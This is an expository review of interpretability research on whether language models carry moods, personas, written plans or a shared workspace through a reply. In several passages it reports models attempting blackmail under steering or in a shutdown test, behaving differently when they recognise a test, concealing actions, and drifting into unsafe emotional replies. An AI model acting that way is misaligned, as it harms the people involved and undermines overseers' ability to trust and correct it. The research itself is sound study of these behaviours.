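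## Is a mood held through a reply or rebuilt at each word?

A planned rhyme matters at one point in a line, but the gentle tone of a reply to the bereaved owner has to last for eighty tokens. The model could sustain that tone in several ways. It could keep an emotional signal active in the hidden state at every position, even where the signal makes no difference to the next word. It could work out the sadness of the message once and store it in the key-value cache, where attention heads retrieve it when it is useful. Or it could store no emotion and derive the right tone again at each token from words like "died" and "sorry".

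These mechanisms would usually produce the same reply, so the text alone doesn't show which is at work. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) found that over eight turns of pressure, the average frustration in replies by Google's Gemma 27B rose from 1.5 to 5.5, on a scale where 5 counts as high. This looks very much like a building mood, but it could also come from the earlier turns in the context, including the model's own complaints, because frustrated text makes more frustrated text likely.

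The most detailed evidence from hidden states comes from Sofroniew and colleagues' study of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### How to read an emotion from hidden states

Sofroniew and colleagues chose 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, they had Claude write 12 stories on each of 100 everyday topics, such as a neighbor who wants to install a fence, for a total of 205,200 stories. They banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so each story had to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations, speech and thoughts. In one story about nervousness, a player paces outside a coach's office with sweaty palms.

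The researchers then ran the model on these stories and averaged its hidden states from the 50th token onwards, when the emotion should be clear. If $\bar h_e$ is the average for emotion $e$, the emotion vector is

$$v_e=(I-UU^{\top})\left(\bar h_e-\frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'}\bar h_{e'}\right)$$

The subtraction removes what the stories for all the emotions have in common. The columns of $U$ are the main directions in which hidden states vary across emotionally neutral dialogues, and multiplying by $I-UU^{\top}$ removes those directions too. What remains should mostly reflect the emotion. The researchers take a reading by measuring how strongly a hidden state points along $v_e$, usually in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

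Claude wrote the stories, so the vectors might only capture its storytelling habits. To check, Sofroniew and colleagues tested them on a large collection of other documents and chats, and found that the passages with the highest readings for each vector illustrated that vector's emotion. They also calculated how each vector would change the logits if it acted on them directly. The "sad" vector raises the logits of words such as "grief", "tears" and "lonely".

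In the most convincing check, the researchers vary only the dose in a user's message, "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain". As the dose rises to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" reading just before the reply goes up and the "calm" reading goes down. The rest of the message stays the same, so a simple association between words and emotions can't explain the change, and the model has to combine the number with the drug.

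The vectors also form a pattern familiar from psychology. They differ most along a direction from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, which psychologists call valence. This direction correlates with human ratings at 0.81. The second main direction roughly matches arousal, the intensity of an emotion, with a correlation of 0.66.

### How the reading changes from layer to layer

In another test, a user married for ten years says that things have been "really hard" or "really good" lately. The rest of the message is identical in both versions and describes a big anniversary party with close friends and live music.

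In early layers, the readings differ between the two versions at "hard" and "good" but are almost the same for the words about the party. In later layers, the "happy" reading still differs through those identical words. The difference is greatest at "throwing", stays small for the rest of the party description, and becomes large again just before the reply. Attention must have carried the difference forward, because the words are the same. This is some evidence that emotional context lasts, but the effect weakens quickly within the message.

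Negation shows a similar change. Early layers respond to a positive emotion word in much the same way whether the user writes about feeling the emotion or not feeling it. By the late layers, the reading is close to zero in the negated version and still strongly positive in the version without negation. Tigges and colleagues had found something similar for sentiment in smaller models.

Early layers therefore seem to represent the emotion the current word usually carries, and later layers the emotion relevant to the coming words. That emotion can differ from the speaker's. In a second prompt about Tylenol, a user feels "really great" and wants more pills. If the dose is 8,000 milligrams instead of 1,000, the "terrified" reading rises in the later layers, although the user expresses no fear. The reading reflects the danger, which a good reply has to address.

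### A reading just before the first word

The conversations in these experiments use plain labels for the speakers, so the last token before the reply is the colon after "Assistant".

To separate the user's emotion from the tone of the reply, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages that call for a reply in a different tone. In one, the user has decided to drive through the night after more than 24 hours without sleep. Readings at the full stop near the end of the user's message were barely correlated with readings at the colon (0.11). The "loving" reading rose at the colon in all eight cases.

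They then had the model write 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the readings over those tokens. The readings at the colon correlated with this average at 0.87, and those at the full stop at only 0.59. The colon readings therefore account for about 76% of the variation in the average, and the full stop readings for about 35%. The model apparently represents the tone of its reply before it writes the first word, and that tone isn't just a copy of the user's.

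This is limited evidence for a lasting tone. Eight prompts are few, and 20 tokens cover little more than an opening sentence. The colon is also next to the reply, so an emotion reading there could be high just because it helps with the first word, even if the model worked out the tone of each later word afresh. Some of the correlation may come from readings such as "loving" that are high whenever the Assistant speaks.

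The correlation doesn't show that the state at the colon causes the later tone either. In Hanna and Ameisen's experiment with animals in stories, for instance, a probe could predict the coming animal from a position that had little influence on which animal appeared.

### Readings that follow the passage

The readings vary more within a reply than they should if the model held one mood throughout. In one conversation, a user believes that their late grandfather communicates by flickering the lights. The "loving" reading is high while the reply acknowledges the comfort the user finds in this, and it falls when the reply explains that brains are good at finding patterns, even though the reply as a whole is kind.

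Sofroniew and colleagues call the emotion vectors "local" for this reason. When Claude writes a story, the vectors follow the character's emotions, and they may return to emotions that suit the Assistant when the story ends. A human mood usually persists, so a person who has just received terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence.

A model can bring back an emotion after the passage describing it has ended. The researchers tested this with 16 texts in which one person feels one emotion and a second person feels another, followed by a sentence that mentions both again. For example, if a text describes a calm friend and an angry brother and later refers to the friend as "her", the reading for "calm" at that word is low in the early layers and rises in the later ones, while the reading for "angry" stays low. A pronoun has no emotional meaning of its own, so the model must have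 retrieved the friend's emotion from earlier in the text, and it didn't need to keep "calm" active at every word in between.

### The emotion of whoever is speaking

A reply to the dog's owner involves two emotional states, the owner's grief and the Assistant's gentle concern. To see how a model keeps such states apart, Sofroniew and colleagues used invented dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, each with a randomly chosen emotion. For example, the human might be excited and the assistant melancholy. From each speaker's turns, they extracted separate vectors for the human's emotion and the assistant's.

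The model represented the human's emotion during the human's turn in nearly the same direction as the Assistant's emotion during the Assistant's turn. It represented the non-speaker's emotion in a different direction, almost at right angles to the first. This also held when the speakers were called "Person 1" and "Person 2". The model therefore seems to have one set of directions for the present speaker and another for the other speaker, and neither set is specific to the Assistant.

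So the owner's sadness should lie along a present-speaker direction during the message and an other-speaker direction during the reply. This would let the model take the grief into account without writing as if it were grieving too. Sofroniew and colleagues report that the other-speaker vectors also seem to reflect how the present speaker might react.

This arrangement makes a permanently active mood, at least in its simplest form, less likely. To maintain the Assistant's mood through a conversation, the model would have to represent it along one set of directions while the Assistant speaks and another while the user does. The researchers can't rule out a separate representation of the Assistant's emotions that their method missed.

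### The search for a constant state

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked directly for a signal that shows what a character feels at every token, whether or not the emotion matters there. They generated five kinds of dialogue, each with an introduction that described a character's emotional state. They trained a single classifier to identify which of 15 emotions the character had, using hidden states from that character's turns. Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

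| What the character does | Accuracy on dialogues held back for testing |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71% |
| Hides the emotion | 76% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 39% |
| Writes a story | 76% |
| Talks about other people | 83% |

These figures look like good evidence for a lasting state, although accuracy was lowest, at 39%, in conversations on a neutral topic. Those conversations are the stricter test of a background mood because the topic itself doesn't suggest an emotion. Even there, accuracy was almost six times the chance level.

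The classifier then failed on natural documents, where its readings were generally very low and the passages that activated it most strongly had little recognizable emotional content. It had probably learned peculiarities of the generated dialogues. During this search, the researchers found a representation of "deflected" emotion, which is active when, for example, a character stays calm in a situation that would normally provoke anger. This representation encodes the concept of concealing an emotion, not a constant record of the concealed feeling.

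Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, notes that Sofroniew and colleagues did not report the same numerical check for their main emotion vectors. Hollowell ran it on vectors from Google's Gemma 2 27B. All 171 had readings at least one standard deviation higher, and typically two, on stories about their own emotion than on natural text. The natural-text passages with the highest readings also fit the emotion. Vectors for the emotion of the moment can therefore pass this test, at least in Gemma, so the constant-state classifier's failure in Claude isn't simply due to the test being impossible to pass.

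Sofroniew and colleagues found no persistently active state, but the classifier could detect only linear patterns, and they say their methods may have missed one.

### Recall through attention

If Claude does keep a lasting emotional state for a character, Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that it is either represented nonlinearly or held implicitly in the keys and values of earlier positions. Attention heads could then retrieve it when needed, as they seem to do for the calm friend. A long reply would keep a consistent tone because similar emotion concepts repeatedly become active. At positions where the emotion doesn't matter, a probe on the hidden state might find nothing, even though the information would still be available a few words later.

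This is plausible because models store similar information this way. In Pythia, a comma held a summary of the sentiment of the text before it, and later heads used that summary.

An experiment on preferences provides closer evidence, although Sofroniew and colleagues designed it for another purpose. They listed 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They had the model choose between the activities in all 4,032 ordered pairs, then used its choices to rate each activity with Elo, the rating system used in chess. Activities with a high "blissful" reading tended to score well (a correlation of 0.71), and those with a high "hostile" reading tended to score badly (−0.74).

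They then steered the model with an emotion vector at the words describing half of the activities. "Blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, the chance of choosing one activity over another that differs by $\Delta$ points is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

If the model would normally choose an activity over an alternative half the time, it would choose that activity about 77% of the time with the "blissful" vector added and about 15% with the "hostile" vector added. Across the 35 vectors tested, the effect of steering was closely related to the original correlation.

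The model gives its answer after the descriptions, and the researchers changed nothing at the position of the answer, so attention must have carried the effect there from the stored states. In this case, the stored emotion seems more like a label on one option than a mood. Many of the pairs combined a steered activity with an unsteered one, and a general good mood would have made both more attractive.

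Sofroniew and colleagues also steered an early version of the model throughout a test scenario, and adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%. Because steering imposes the emotion from outside, this result shows what a constant emotional signal could do but doesn't show that the model normally has one.

Whatever the cache stores is also temporary. According to *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026), emotional activations exist only while a model processes a particular context and reset when the conversation ends. The paper proposes adding them back later as a kind of emotional memory, which ordinary models lack.

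Current evidence suggests that the model more likely recalls or reconstructs a mood than keeps a signal active throughout the reply. The experiments on Claude don't clearly distinguish recall from reconstruction. When the "sad" reading rises at the fortieth token of a reply, attention heads may have copied a stored representation of sadness from the end of the owner's message, or they may have copied the information that a dog died, from which later layers recomputed the sadness.

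### A steady tone from training

The weights can also keep a tone steady, because they are the same in every run. To see how post-training affects this, Sofroniew and colleagues compared readings at the colon before the reply in the finished model and in the version that had only been pre-trained. Post-training raised the readings for "brooding", "reflective", "gloomy" and "vulnerable", and lowered those for "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful".

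The changes were similar for neutral and emotionally difficult prompts, with a correlation of 0.90. When a user calls the model basically perfect, the pre-trained version gives a flattered reply, while the finished one writes that such praise makes it "a bit uncomfortable". A shift that appears in nearly every context resembles temperament more than mood. It needs no memory from one token to the next, and it could push eighty separate predictions towards the same restrained tone.

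The comparison assumes that an emotion vector means the same thing before and after post-training. Hollowell's results make this more plausible, since Gemma 2 27B has a similar arrangement of emotion vectors without any post-training, but Gemma belongs to a different family of models.

### What other researchers could reproduce

Hollowell's study is the closest replication so far. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new set of 205,200 stories to the same design, and Hollowell extracted the 171 vectors from Gemma. Valence was again the main dimension and correlated with human ratings at 0.72. Arousal correlated at 0.67, but only with the full list of emotions and in later layers, so Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated. The tokens' starting vectors, before any layer, already gave a correlation of 0.48 for valence, so some of the structure comes from the words themselves.

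van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found valence in two smaller chat models, with correlations of up to 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. But it appeared at very different depths. In Apertus, it was almost absent from the first half of the layers and then emerged quickly. In Gemma, it was strongest well before the middle and then largely disappeared from the main dimension. The sequence in Claude, from the feeling of a word to the feeling of the reply, may therefore not describe every model. The match with arousal also depended on which model had written the stories.

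Emotion vectors occur in even smaller models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) studied nine of them and found that steering worked in models with as few as 124 million parameters. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) found that the similarities between emotions in a small Qwen model closely matched those in a small Llama model (rank correlation 0.81), although the two models behaved quite differently.

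Neither Hollowell nor van der Ben and colleagues repeated the comparison at the colon or the search for a constant state. Those two results matter most for the question of mood, and they come from a single model that outsiders can't inspect.

Hollowell also found a problem with reading emotions token by token. In a large collection of natural text, 53% of the vectors had their highest reading on a numeral, a punctuation mark, a blank space or a function word. Random directions did this even more often, so the pattern is partly a general feature of extreme readings. The emotion word itself appeared in 148 of the highest-scoring documents, but the highest reading fell on it in only nine of them. In "NAME_1 was overjoyed", where "NAME_1" replaces a real name, the reading for joy peaks on the "1".

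A spike at one token doesn't show exactly where the emotion is relevant. This weakens arguments based on color-coded displays of single conversations more than it weakens the controlled tests. In the experiments with the Tylenol dose and the anniversary, the researchers compared readings at the same token in two nearly identical messages, so the oddities of that token largely cancel out.

A vector can also be easy to read without being very important. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) removed the space spanned by eight emotion directions from two small Qwen2.5 models while the models classified tweets as positive or negative. Accuracy fell by 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than it did after an equally large random change. On movie reviews, the extra loss was only about 0.6 points and not statistically reliable. The models seem to have used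 those directions only slightly, though classifying a tweet is a different task from writing a gentle reply, and these models are tiny compared with Claude.

### Emotions or situations

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, doubts that the vectors represent emotions. A model might instead represent features of a situation, such as how few options are left or whether an action can be undone. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a method that starts from 171 emotion words would find directions that match emotions even if the model doesn't organize its computation around emotions.

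The example of the cheerful user with the dangerous dose fits this view well, since "terrified" tracked a hazard that the user hadn't noticed. Peiris relies mainly on Anthropic's report about a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In that model, a vector for "paranoia" and one for the trait "perfectionist" both led to more deliberation and fewer destructive actions. An emotion and a character trait could have the same effect if both move the model towards a situation that calls for care.

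If Peiris is right, the model can write the gentle reply without holding a mood. The message about the dog stays in the context, so each run can respond to a conversation with someone who has just lost a pet. Peiris acknowledges that both interpretations predict most of the published results, and proposes testing them by applying the emotion vectors to episodes in which the Mythos model concealed its actions, which Anthropic had analyzed using other features. If the emotion readings stayed flat while features for concealment were active, the emotion vectors would be missing something important about the situation.

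Neither interpretation implies that the model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues state that their work doesn't address subjective experience, and note that a language model has no body and applies the same vectors to itself and to fictional characters. *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, a short account from Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, calls it debatable whether such models can teach us even about the mechanisms behind emotion in biological brains.

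### Separating the stored emotion from the words

In an ordinary conversation, the text determines everything in the cache. A sad message and a stored sadness therefore always occur together, and researchers would have to separate them artificially:

1. Give the model the message "My dog died this morning" and start the reply with forty fixed, fairly neutral tokens.
2. Remove the sadness direction from the hidden states of the message, so that the stored keys and values change while the words stay the same.
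3. Let the model continue from the forty-first token, and have people who don't know which version they are reading rate how gentle the continuation is.
4. Repeat this with random directions, and with the sadness direction added to a message such as "My dog ate this morning".

If removing the stored sadness made the continuation less gentle and adding sadness made it more gentle, the tone would depend on an emotion stored in the cache. If the tone hardly changed, the model would probably be rebuilding it from the facts, or using a copy of the sadness that the researchers had missed. Blocking attention to the message, and then to the reply's first tokens, would show where the information for the later words comes from.

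A different test could detect a mood in the everyday sense, which influences judgments that have nothing to do with its cause. After the message about the dog, the researchers could have the model choose between unrelated activities, as in the preference experiment. If its choices became gloomier, they could remove the stored sadness and check whether the change disappeared.

The comparison at the colon also needs hundreds of prompts and replies of several hundred tokens, to show how fast the correlation of 0.87 declines. Researchers could then change the emotion only at the colon and keep the opening sentence fixed. An open chat model would suit these experiments. Hollowell has released the vectors for Gemma 2 27B, but they come from the version without post-training, so researchers would first have to check that they still work in the chat version.

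## Do a trained character, written reasoning or a shared workspace direct the reply?

A reply to the bereaved owner usually opens with sympathy, says something about losing a dog, and ends with a question or an offer to talk. A plan for a rhyme covers only one line, and a stored sadness would affect the tone of the sentences more than their order, so neither explains this structure. Something else might coordinate the whole reply, even if the model has no word-by-word plan. The main candidates are the character a model acquires in post-training, the reasoning many current models write before they answer, and a small set of internal representations that many components share.

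### The assistant as a character

Post-training makes one character, a helpful and even-tempered assistant, the model's default speaker.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this character in the hidden states of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They extended the "persona vectors" of Chen and colleagues, who in 2025 had found directions for traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter the user. Lu and colleagues had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each. They averaged the hidden states over all tokens of the replies to get a vector $\bar h_r$ for each role, and did the same for the model speaking as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the default and the average of the $R$ roles that the model played fully:

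$$v=\bar h_{\text{Assistant}}-\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar h_r$$

In all three models, this axis lies close to the main direction along which the roles differ. Consultants and reviewers are near the Assistant, while bards and ghosts are far away.

Steering along the axis changes who seems to be speaking. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen to be a debugger and asked its name, it normally gave its name as Qwen. When they steered it away from the Assistant, it gave its name as "Alex Carter" and described a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose.

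The axis comes partly from pre-training. Lu and colleagues also steered versions of Gemma and Llama that had only been pre-trained, and had them continue "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant produced more descriptions of therapists and consultants. The gentle voice in the reply about the dog may therefore come in large part from the counselors and advisers in the pre-training text.

Directions for narrower traits affect emotional language more directly. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) extracted separate directions for pairs of opposing traits, such as "nurturing" and "evil", or "patient" and "hostile". Steering towards the kinder trait in a pair made replies more emotionally attuned, and steering towards its opposite made them more hostile.

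### How the character drifts

Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to the Assistant in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. In one case, a simulated user confided a traumatic experience and gradually withdrew from other people. Qwen eventually produced the promise "I will be with you forever" and missed a possible allusion to suicide.

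To prevent this, Lu and colleagues set a minimum value $\tau$ for the reading along the axis:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0)$$

Here $\langle h,v\rangle$ is the reading of the hidden state $h$ along the axis. If the minimum is 5 and the reading is 3, the formula adds 2 units of the Assistant direction. If the reading is 6, it changes nothing. In the replayed conversation, Qwen still offered support but also encouraged the user to reach out to other people. The method also removed nearly 60% of the harmful replies to prompts that use a false persona to get around a model's training. Overall scores on four tests of ability, including one of emotional intelligence, did not fall.

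Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position on the axis depends mostly on the user's latest message and not on its earlier position. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. These measurements suggest that drift is not a gradual change in the character's state. This is probably right, but the comparison is indirect because the size of a move also depends on where the model started, which may not be predictable from the latest message. A formula that included both the message and the earlier position would be a better test.

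*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a view in which post-training never fully specifies the assistant's character and the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training data, which would make drift unsurprising. A conversation about grief could then bring in patterns from therapists, close friends or characters in novels.

The axis is also a simplification. *PersonaManifold* (2026) describes researchers steering a model in a straight line from a conflict-averse pediatrician to a combative trial lawyer. Halfway between them, the model responded to a colleague's attack by saying it would "both appreciate and challenge the criticism", rather than sounding like a moderately firm person. The space of characters may therefore be curved. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) treats named directions as practical readings, not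 psychological assessments, and warns that a model's apparent distance from the Assistant depends on which model's hidden states are used to measure it.

If the character stayed active throughout a reply, it would contradict the claim that no lasting state runs through the text. Lu and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of each reply, so their results can't show whether the signal is steady from the first word to the last. The character doesn't contradict the other two claims, because a direction in the hidden states is not a component that controls the rest, and a tendency to sound calm and helpful doesn't specify which words are coming.

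Researchers could test for a lasting state by keeping the wording of the reply's first sentence fixed and shifting the hidden states along the axis only in that sentence. If later readings returned to normal within a few words, the model would be rebuilding the character from its weights and the conversation. If they stayed shifted, the cache would be carrying the change forward.

### Phrases that recur across replies

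Post-training also makes a model's replies to the same prompt more alike, as if they followed a shared outline. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) sampled 100 replies to each of 80 short prompts, both from models trained on human feedback and from the pre-trained models behind them. They restricted the sampling from the pre-trained models so that the two sets of replies were about equally varied.

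In models trained on human feedback, the most common run of ten words or word pieces appeared in an average of 60% of the replies to a prompt. A quarter of the replies shared a run of 25, which is about a sentence. Li and colleagues then lined up the 100 replies using software for comparing biological sequences, and looked for passages of at least 30 characters at the same place in at least a fifth of them. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, several of these "anchor spans" appeared in the same order in nearly all replies to a prompt, with more varied text in between. Replies from the pre-trained version had no such structure.

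Li and colleagues call the anchor spans an implicit blueprint. They suggest that a model can write a long text more easily if certain phrases are almost sure to appear in it. This makes sense because the program picks each token at random, and the model can make the text lead up to a phrase that will appear almost regardless of which tokens are picked.

However, a model could repeat phrases without representing them in advance. On its own text, a model trained on human feedback gave its most likely token a probability of nearly 0.9 on average, while the pre-trained models stayed well below 0.7. As a rough illustration, a sequence of ten tokens would come out the same 35% of the time if each token had a probability of 0.9, but only 3% of the time at 0.7. Higher token probabilities can therefore produce many repeated phrases. Li and colleagues also found that probes could predict the next few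 tokens more accurately in a model trained on human feedback, but they attribute this to the text being more predictable.

The overlap between replies was especially high at the beginning and the end. Replies that differ in the middle but end alike look more like the result of an outline. But many answers close with a conventional summary, and a model can predict from the text already written when one is due.

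Later research on hidden states only partly supports the blueprint. Maar and colleagues found that models generally scored higher on measures of planning after post-training. But when Pochinkov and colleagues tried to read an outline of a whole reply from the hidden states at the end of the prompt, they recovered the subject and very little detail. An internal outline would contradict the claim that the model has no representation of the coming text. Researchers could test for one by altering the information about a late anchor span and checking whether the sentences before it change too.

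### Reasoning written before the answer

Many current models write their reasoning before the reply. For the message about the dog, this might include "Offer condolences, don't give advice yet, and end by asking about the dog." This plan consists of ordinary tokens, so attention heads can attend to it just as they attend to the owner's message. When the reply reaches "so hard.", heads that attend to "end by asking" can make "What" more likely as the next token.

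Writing a plan down also avoids two limits on hidden plans. Later random token choices can't change a written plan, and the reasoning behind it can have more steps than the model has layers.

The Anthropic study *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) showed that written steps can do work otherwise done in hidden states. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the most active concepts in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while it solved school maths problems. This harmed the model's performance much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly.

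Written reasoning can also include something like the search that LeCun says language models lack. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that had to repair a mail server. In its reasoning, the model predicted that changing one setting wouldn't work, because the server would reject unknown recipients before it used that setting. The model then chose a different fix before taking any action. Writing a condolence message rarely requires comparing options this way.

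A model may still write a plan and then ignore it. An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues suggests how strongly existing text can influence what follows. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options such as improving animal welfare and keeping food costs low. When it had a clear preference, they started its answer with the option it normally rejected, and in 88% of cases it went on to argue for that option. When they started its answer with a factual error, or with a choice that clearly didn't suit the person described, it argued for the mistake only 3% of the time. So the model usually continues from words it would not have chosen, unless it can recognize them as wrong. But the inserted words were part of the answer itself, and a plan in a separate block of reasoning may have less influence.

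The reasoning and the reply can also match because both depend on the same hidden states. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a fictional test in which an AI system learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. They suppressed concepts such as "fake" and "scenario". The share of runs in which the model wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The researchers suppressed the concepts at every token, so they may have changed the reasoning and the action separately. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model had behaved well because it wrote that this was a test. This fits the warning from Kambhampati and colleagues against treating written reasoning as a record of thinking.

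If a model follows a written plan, it has a representation of the coming text, contrary to the claim that it has none, although this representation is in text that anyone can read. The plan may also have a lasting influence on tone, because an instruction such as "keep it gentle" remains available until the end of the reply. The plan doesn't give any component of the model control over the others.

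Researchers could test how much the reply depends on the written plan by changing "end by asking about the dog" to "end by suggesting a helpline", leaving everything else the same, and letting the model continue. If the reply ended with the helpline, the plan would have directed it. If the reply still ended by asking about the dog, then probably either the message alone was enough to produce that question or the model had selected it before writing the plan.

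### A workspace in the middle layers

Gurnee and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether language models have something like a global workspace. According to the neuroscientific theory of that name, many specialized brain processes work separately, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can access. People can then report the information and reason with it. Gurnee and colleagues looked for these functions in Claude and took no position on whether it has experiences.

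Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction for every token in the vocabulary. They measured how a small change in the hidden state $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, would affect the final hidden states at that position and all later ones. They then averaged the result over positions and a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

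Multiplying a hidden state by $J_\ell$ and then by the matrix that normally produces the logits gives a score for each token. A high score for "grief" means the hidden state contains something that tends to make the model write "grief", now or later. The averaging in $J_\ell$ removes effects specific to one text.

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the highest-scoring words are mostly noise. In the last few layers, they are predictions of the next token. In the layers between, they often name concepts that appear neither in the text nor in the next word. About 25 of these directions are typically active at once, and they account for less than 10% of the variation in the hidden states.

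Gurnee and colleagues tested nine messages in which a user mentions a recent death while asking for practical help, for example with preserving a late relative's letters. They tracked the words "sorry", "loss", "grief" and "sympathy". Both the finished model and its pre-trained version had these words near the top of the list during the reply. In the finished model, the words also tended to appear there earlier, while it was still processing the user's message. They don't help predict how the user's sentence will continue, so their early appearance is unlikely to be a by-product of next-token prediction. But the researchers tested only nine messages, and they didn't remove the words to see whether the replies became less sympathetic.

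### What happens when researchers edit the workspace

To test whether the model uses these concepts, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of two directions in a hidden state and left the rest unchanged. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model normally answers 8. When they swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant", it answered 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, swaps like this produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

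They also applied the method to a couplet that begins "The soldier marched into the night". The word "fight" was present at the start of the second line, which normally ended in "the coming fight". When they replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "the morning light". Both words rhyme with "night", so looking up the rhyme sound can't explain why "coming" also changed to "morning". This is some of the better evidence for backward planning, but it is a single example and doesn't show how early in the line the preparation begins.

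The workspace influences only some of what the model writes. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model short passages in Spanish, asked different questions about them, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the hidden states at each question's words.

| Task | Normal response | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
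| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |

The model needed the concept to answer questions about the language, but not to write Spanish. It might simply have taken the language from the unchanged passage. However, a similar experiment on line lengths changed every position, and the model still broke its lines at the same point, even though it gave the wrong length when asked.

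Larger interventions had equally selective effects. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active directions at each position, Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions. The strongest version of the intervention made it worse than Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, at writing sonnets and answering questions with a hidden step. Under a milder version, its descriptions of someone opening a letter from a person who hadn't written in years stayed detailed, but they read more like a log of events and said far less about how the moment felt. Stories also lost emotional language, although their overall quality fell only slightly.

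So the workspace probably adds something beyond fluency to a good letter of condolence. Without it, a model might still write grammatical sentences about the dog's death but convey less of what the loss was like for the owner.

### A director or a common store

Most of the evidence fits a shared workspace that makes information available to other components, rather than one that directs the reply by selecting what happens next. Gurnee and colleagues found a group of attention heads, about 1% of those in the workspace layers, that are unusually good at copying workspace concepts from one position to another. Switching them off removed many concepts from later positions and made the model much worse at reporting a concept that the researchers had planted. But the model's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when the researchers switched off the same number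 of random heads. If these heads directed the text, switching them off should have disrupted it far more.

A store can still have a large influence because its contents affect many later steps. It is not yet clear what determines those contents, though Gurnee and colleagues found that the task matters. The label for a passage's verb tense appeared when they asked about the tense but not when they asked for the next word. They did not identify the components that select the contents. If a few heads turned out to do this for many tasks, they would be the best candidates yet for something that directs the reply.

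The method has other weaknesses, most of which Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. It finds only concepts with single-token names. It lists words without showing how they relate, so "dog", "owner" and "grief" could appear without any sign of who is grieving. Some lists make no sense to a human reader.

The comparison with the brain is a separate matter. Anthropic invited comments from Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory. Their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), explains that the study was still changing during their exchanges with one of its authors, partly in response to their questions. The commentary is therefore informed but not fully independent. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the findings don't settle whether Claude has subjective experiences.

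The workspace most clearly contradicts the claim that a model has no representation of the coming text, because "fight" was present before the model wrote the line ending in it. It may also contradict the claim that no lasting state runs through a reply, at least over short stretches. In the middle layers, the same concept often ranked at the top across neighboring tokens. When the researchers gave the model a list of animals followed by a list of colors, animal words stayed active throughout the first list, but color words displaced them within a few words of the second. In the reply to the dog's owner, "grief" might stay active while the text is about the loss and disappear once it turns to practical matters such as cremation.

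None of this contradicts the claim that no component controls the others. To test it, researchers would have to find the components that determine which concepts enter the workspace. They could then make those components select "advice" instead of "sympathy" just before the reply to the bereaved owner, without changing anything later. If the order and purpose of the whole reply changed, those components would have directed it. If only the first sentence changed, the rest of the model would have kept working from the message and the words already written.
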